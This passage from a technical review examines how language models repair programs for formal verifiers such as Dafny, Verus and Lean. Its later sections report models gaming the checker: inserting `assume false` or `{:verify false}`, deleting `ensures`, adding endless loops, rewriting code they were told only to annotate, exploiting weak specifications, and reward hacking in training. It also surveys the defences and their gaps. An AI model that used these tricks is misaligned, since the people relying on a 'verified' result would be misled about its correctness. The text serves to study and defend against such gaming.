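The second stage is necessary because a bounded search can miss violations. In one example, a program searches a list for its smallest element. A proof failed for a step that moves the index i from 0 to 1, although i starts at 1 and never decreases. None of the seven patterns applied, so GPT-5 received general advice and added the guard 1 ≤ i to the event. The proof then succeeded, but the guard only prevents the event from occurring when i is 0. Adding 1 ≤ i as an invariant would also have required a proof that i is never 0.

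On 27 systems, the final models covered and proved 93.8% of the requirements, compared with 83.5% when Wang and colleagues removed the rules and the fixed edits. Both versions had the model checker's results and the unfinished proofs, so the difference came from guidance on how to use them. Wang and colleagues did not test a version without the traces, so how much the traces contributed is unknown.

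### Marking the place to edit

A tool can also tell the model where to make the change. Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Laurel* for lemmas from three real Dafny projects. They removed one assertion from each lemma so that its proof failed, then gave GPT-4o ten attempts to supply a new one. Laurel uses Dafny's error message to find the failed condition and the branch of the proof that leads to it, then puts a placeholder for the new assertion in that branch, as close as possible before the failure.

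| Prompt, in addition to the lemma | Proofs restored, of 145 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% |
| Error message | about 15% |
| Placeholder | 34.4% |
| Placeholder and error message | 26.2% |
| Placeholder and random assertions from the project | 51.7% |
| Placeholder and assertions from similar proofs | 56.6% |

The placeholder helped much more than the message it came from, and using both worked less well than using the placeholder alone. Mugnier and colleagues observed that the message often led GPT-4o to repeat the failed condition as its assertion. Each setup was run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

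They also tried Dafny's counterexamples during development and report, without giving figures, that GPT-4o seemed to struggle with them. This is weak evidence about counterexamples in general, because the lemmas were true, so any counterexample to them would have been spurious.

Laurel marks a single place for a new assertion, but some proofs need more than one. Silva's DAISY combines a location from Dafny's error message with locations suggested by a language model. In one example, the error message pointed to the line before a failed assertion, and the model suggested a place inside that assertion's proof. The program verified only with new assertions in both places. DAISY repaired 86% of programs with one missing assertion and 36% of those with two.

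The arithmetic-repair tool by Wu and colleagues looks for faults in code rather than gaps in proofs. It calculates what must be true after each statement and checks whether that implies the specification. For example, a program for the absolute value of x might return x × 1 instead of −x when x is negative. The implication fails for that branch, so the tool marks the line.

The tool's list of suspicious lines contained the real fault in 89.7% of programs, but it also included, on average, about half of all lines in one group of programs and about 70% in the other. A random list of the same length would often have contained the fault too. The repair rate of up to 74.18% with GPT-4o mini is also hard to attribute to the tool. Some successful repairs changed lines that the tool had not marked, even though it is supposed to request repairs only for marked lines, so the prompts in that test may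 have marked the true faulty line.

The tool can also mark the symptom instead of the cause. In one program, the statement `s := 1 + 2` should have been `s := 1 + 1`, and the next statement was `s := s + 1`. The check failed after the second statement, so the tool marked only that one. If it is changed to `s := s`, the program produces the right final value and verifies, but the first statement is still wrong.

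### What a marked line leaves undecided

When the kind of repair is known, marking the fault's location can spare the model much of the reasoning that a counterexample is meant to prompt. For example, if the model only has to correct an arithmetic expression, few changes are plausible once the line is marked. But the model may still need to work out what the line should do. In another of the BRISC-V bugs, GPT-5.5 found the faulty index from the code alone but replaced it with another wrong one. It found the right index only after seeing the failing assertions. In Laurel, nearly two thirds of the proofs still failed when GPT-4o was given only the location for the assertion.

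Each of these tools is also designed for one kind of repair. Wu and colleagues' tool treats the specification as correct and looks for a faulty line of code, while Laurel and DAISY treat the code as correct and add only assertions. In the array-maximum example, marking the line that initializes m would help with version A, whose code is wrong, but would mislead the model about version B, which only needs a stronger invariant. Neither the marked line nor the error message distinguishes the two cases.

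No published experiment appears to compare giving a model only the fault's location, only a counterexample, or both on the same failures. The comparison would be most useful on a mix of wrong programs and weak invariants, because the tools for Dafny have so far been tested on only one kind of defect at a time.

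## Repairs that satisfy the checker without mending the defect

A repair loop stops when the checker accepts a candidate, even if the candidate fixes only the symptom. Repair tools that predate language models had the same problem. They searched for any change that made a program's failing tests pass, and in 2015 Qi et al. and Smith et al. reported that such tools produced patches that passed the tests but were still wrong, which researchers call overfitting. *Automatic Programming* (2024) explains that a test suite is an incomplete specification because it only lists inputs with expected outputs. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) studied 224 real Java bugs and found deep limitations in generating more tests as a remedy.

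As the array-maximum program showed, a full proof rules out faulty repairs that pass only because some inputs went untested, while a bounded check can still let some through. Neither helps if the specification is too weak, since a proof can cover every input and still prove the wrong property. Proofs, unlike tests, also let a model state a fact and tell the verifier to accept it without proving it.

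### Added assumptions and altered specifications

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a system that produced 6.9 million verified programs as training data for Verus. Language models wrote the proofs, and the researchers noticed that smaller models in particular tended to cheat.

In one case, a function had to return true exactly when every number in a list was below a threshold t. Its loop returned false at the first number that was t or more, and the function returned true if the loop finished. The proof needed an invariant that all the numbers checked so far were below t. Instead of adding this invariant, the model used an `assume` statement after the loop to assume that all the numbers were below t, and Verus accepted the function.

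The code in this example is correct, so the assumption hid a missing proof rather than a bug. But with the same assumption, Verus would also have accepted a loop that looked only for numbers greater than t and missed those equal to t.

The most common form of cheating was altering the specification. In a lemma about the size of a set, the model deleted the word `ensures` before the postconditions, which turned them into preconditions. The lemma then assumed that the set had the right size.

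Another model put an endless loop just before a function's return statement. A postcondition describes the result when the function returns, so a function that never returns can satisfy any of them. Verus now prevents this by requiring a proof that every loop ends.

The paper gives no rates for these three kinds of cheating. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark paper, describes similar cases. One model added `assume false`, from which Dafny can prove anything, and another switched verification off with `{:verify false}`. Dafny reported "3 verified, 0 errors" for the program with `assume false`, the same result as for a genuine proof of that program.

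### Changing the program instead of its proof

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to add invariants to a Dafny program and changed the code instead. The program moves the elements of an array X that are no larger than p towards the front. The index a marks the next place to fill, and the index b starts at a + 1 and increases by 1 until it reaches n. Whenever the element at b is no larger than p, the loop swaps it with the element at a and increases a by 1.

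The model proposed the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n and changed the starting value of b from a + 1 to a. With the original value, this invariant fails on entry when a = n, because b is then n + 1, and the change makes it hold. The known solution leaves the code unchanged and uses an invariant that allows b to reach n + 1.

This seemingly harmless edit changes what the program does. Suppose X = [1, 5], p = 3, a = 0 and n = 2. The original loop reads only the 5 and ends with a = 0, while the edited loop also reads the 1 and ends with a = 1. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often models made such changes.

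### Exploiting an incomplete specification

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, had models write both a program and its proof from a formal specification that they could not edit. One Lean task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. For an input list l and a result r, the specification required r to be sorted and, for every x,

x ∈ r ⇔ (x ∈ l and x occurs exactly once in r)

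The model returned the empty list for every input and proved that this was correct. Both sides of the specification are then false for every x, because no x is in the empty list or occurs once in it. The specification also allows the result r to contain any selection of the elements of the input l. To rule out such results, it would have to require every x in l to occur exactly once in r.

To estimate how common such gaps were, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. A model can still write the intended program when a weak specification doesn't require it, so the share of solutions that exploited a weak specification is probably lower than 9%.

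### Postconditions that say nothing

When a model also writes the specification, it can leave out the difficult part. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found this in VCG, their system for generating verified code. In one component, the specification defined the correct result, but the method's only postcondition required the result to be at least 0. The method just returned 0, which was wrong, and Dafny accepted it.

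They distinguish three levels at which verified code can fail:

- Acceptance: the verifier rejects the program.
- Binding: the verifier accepts it, but no postcondition refers to the specification.
- Fidelity: a postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

Their test for binding reads the program without running it. If a method has postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ, and S is the set of predicates and functions defined in a separate specification file, the method passes when

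n ≥ 1 and some Eᵢ mentions a name in S

In an early audit of VCG, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this test. The test checks only for names, so it rejects a useful postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` written directly in the method, and it accepts a reference to a predicate that is always true. The 27% is therefore not the share of components with meaningless postconditions.

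Vempaty and colleagues also applied the test to an older method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and the system translates it to Python. They ran this method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of coding problems. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

| Collection | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Passed the binding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
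| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs returned the right result. Opus was probably following the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either. Most of the programs also worked, with 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passing the ordinary tests. The results are better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of any tendency to cheat.

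To measure fidelity, the researchers used a version of VCG that enforces the binding test, and ran the programs on hidden tests. In one collection, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed the hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in another. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from the tests themselves.

The specifications seem to have been worse than the programs. In the second collection, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed stricter checks. These compared the preconditions with the intended ones and tested whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. The published figures don't show which check the other programs failed. Breen and colleagues similarly found with AxDafny that verification and runtime tests measure different aspects of generated code.

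### How often models leave the code and specification alone

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly don't change whatever stands in the way of a proof, so the examples above may not be typical. VeriFast is a verifier that also tracks which parts of memory a function may use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each annotated 303 C functions, once for each of three different descriptions of the function's intended behavior. The models could change both the code and the specifications. At least two of the researchers then compared each of the 2,727 results with the original.

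The code's behavior stayed the same in 91.0% of the results. Of the 246 results where it changed, 143 had problems such as invented header files or duplicated code, which cause compiler errors and would not pass a verifier. Another 102, under 4% of all results, had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if` statement.

The models preserved or strengthened the specified behavior in 92% of cases and weakened it in 4%. Nearly all the weakening happened when the intended behavior was described in ordinary language. When the models received formal preconditions and postconditions, they weakened the behavior in only two of 1,818 cases. A few of the strengthened specifications might come from repairs that satisfy the checker without fixing the defect, because a stronger precondition makes a function easier to verify. But only 43 of the results with formal input had strengthened specifications.

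Only 31.4% of the results verified. To find out why the others failed, Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of them by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. They attribute 94% of the errors to limited knowledge of the verifier rather than faulty logic. In one example, the definition of an empty heap data structure already implied the fact the proof needed, but the model had left out the `open` statement that unfolds the definition so VeriFast can use that fact.

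This is good evidence that these models rarely tampered with formal specifications in a first draft. It is weaker evidence about repair, because the models never saw an error message and had no rejection to get around. The study doesn't report how many of the 855 verified results had changed behavior. Even a small number of altered programs would matter if most of them were among those that verified.

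### Breaking the rules and using the room they leave

The table separates changes outside the task from those the rules allowed. It also shows which rates are available and whether each change is known to have followed feedback.

| Change | Allowed? | Measured rate | After verifier feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption or altered specification in Verus training data | No | None | Not stated |
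| Changed starting value in the Dafny loop | No | None | Not stated |
| Empty list returned for a sorting task | Yes | About 9% of sampled specifications were too weak | Not stated |
| No postcondition in Dafny programs | Yes | 89–95% of accepted programs | Not stated |
| Changed code in the VeriFast study | Yes | 9.0% of results | No, first drafts only |
| Weakened specification in the VeriFast study | Yes | 4% of results | No, first drafts only |

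All the measured rates are for changes that the rules allowed. There are documented cases of models breaking an explicit limit on what they may change, but no rates. The two problems need different fixes. Returning an empty list met the formal specification exactly, so the specification needs correcting. When a model rewrites code it was told only to annotate, the fix is a check that rejects the edit.

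### Whether feedback makes symptom repair more likely

To show that feedback pushes models towards symptom repair, a study would have to compare the rate of such repairs in first drafts with the rate after feedback. No published study appears to make this comparison for a formal verifier.

The closest evidence comes from tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used 449 bug reports from Python projects. A model wrote a patch for each bug, and a separate system used the same model to write a test from the bug report. A patch overfitted if it passed this generated test but failed the official ones. If a patch failed the generated test, the model received the test and other information about the failure, and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times.

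| Patches that passed the generated test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 229, of which 50 overfitted (21.8%) | 176, of which 58 overfitted (33.0%) |
| After revision | 22, of which 14 overfitted (63.6%) | 22, of which 13 overfitted (59.1%) |
| Both together | 251, of which 64 overfitted (25.5%) | 198, of which 71 overfitted (35.9%) |

In one example from the web framework Django, a page displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The revised patch converted the data to JSON and passed the generated test. But when the patch could not convert the data, it displayed the placeholder for an empty value instead of the data itself, which an official test required.

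The jump from 21.8% to 63.6% looks like strong evidence against feedback, but the two groups aren't comparable. Revision was used only for bugs on which the first draft had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder. Suppose each attempt produces a correct patch with probability g and an overfitted one that passes the test with probability s. The share of accepted patches that overfit is then

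s / (s + g)

If s is 1%, this share is about 5% when g is 20%, but 33% when g is 2%. Overfitting can therefore be much more common among hard cases even if feedback doesn't change how the model writes patches.

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the revision step without showing the model the test. With Claude, 13 of the 18 patches that passed still overfitted, as did 8 of 14 when the researchers also removed the other information. The figures for GPT-4o were 12 of 17 and 11 of 16. A model can't easily tailor a patch to a test it hasn't seen, so most of the overfitting probably came from hard bugs and imperfect tests. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect of seeing the test.

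Although changing the test would have been easier, the models usually changed only the code. Claude did so in 18 of its 22 successful revisions, and GPT-4o did so in 16 of its own.

Training on a verifier's verdicts gives more reason to worry. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit its training tasks in Dafny. Some specifications included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model earned the full reward by calling it. VeruSyn's developers similarly warn that without filtering, a model trained on its own accepted proofs tends to cheat more and more.

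*SpecRL* (2026), on training models to write specifications, explains how this can happen. A specification such as `ensures true` always verifies, so it can receive a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that fails. SpecRL gives such specifications no reward, and TopoVerus gives none to repairs that alter the code. None of these papers measures how much symptom repair increases without this safeguard. They also concern what a model learns over many tasks, not how it reacts to one error message in a prompt.

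A direct test with a verifier would compare how often symptom repairs occur with counterexamples and with blind resampling on the same failed programs.

### Defences and what they miss

Many defences compare the model's answer with the original file. Lynette, a tool for Verus, compares syntax trees, so changes in layout don't matter. It ignores the contents of proofs so that the model can prove lemmas in any way. *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that an unproved assumption inside a proof therefore passes. The system in that paper adds a check for any new construct that makes Verus trust something without proof. The check covers `assume` statements hidden in a macro, a shorthand that expands into other code, and functions marked `external_body`, whose postconditions Verus accepts without checking the code.

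VeruSyn compares a hash of each function's specification before and after the model's edit. A hash is a short code that changes when the text does, so the comparison catches the deleted `ensures`. It would also reject a harmless rewording such as `b > a` for `a < b`. Because it covers only specifications, it would miss a change to the code like the one in the Dafny loop.

DafnyPro's check catches that change by using Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's answer and requiring the remaining program to be identical to the original. This works well when the code is known to be correct. For version A of the array-maximum program, it would reject every genuine repair, because the code has to change. Fan and colleagues similarly object to freezing both code and specifications, because some programs can't be verified without changing one of them.

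Bans on keywords such as `assume` and `sorry` are simple, but a model can avoid a proof without them, as with the endless loop. A more thorough method is to have the proof assistant list the assumptions behind a finished proof. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) does this for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, with the command `Print Assumptions`. The system recompiles the proof in a clean directory and allows only axioms from the standard library. It also forbids new imports, because they can hide changed definitions. These precautions prevent a false proof of the stated theorem, but they don't help if the theorem is too weak.

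In larger projects, a model may also define new functions and notation, which gives it more ways around a check. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole verified projects, restores everything outside the marked areas to its original form. It then screens the model's own definitions, since one could change the meaning of ≤ and make every specification written with it trivially true. A model can also define a function as a copy of the specification's own answer, which is easy to prove correct, and then use the Lean attribute `implemented_by` to run different code in its place.

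All of these checks would accept the empty list in the sorting task, because the model made only permitted changes and its proof was valid. To catch this kind of repair, a system has to test the specification. Post2Exe, one of the checks that Vempaty and colleagues used, turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. If the postcondition accepts an incorrect output, it is too weak.

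The success of testing a specification against incorrect outputs depends on which outputs are chosen. The specification for the sorting task correctly rejects lists that are out of order or contain duplicates, so tests with only those mistakes would not reveal its defect. At least one test would need an output with an element missing, which the specification wrongly accepts.
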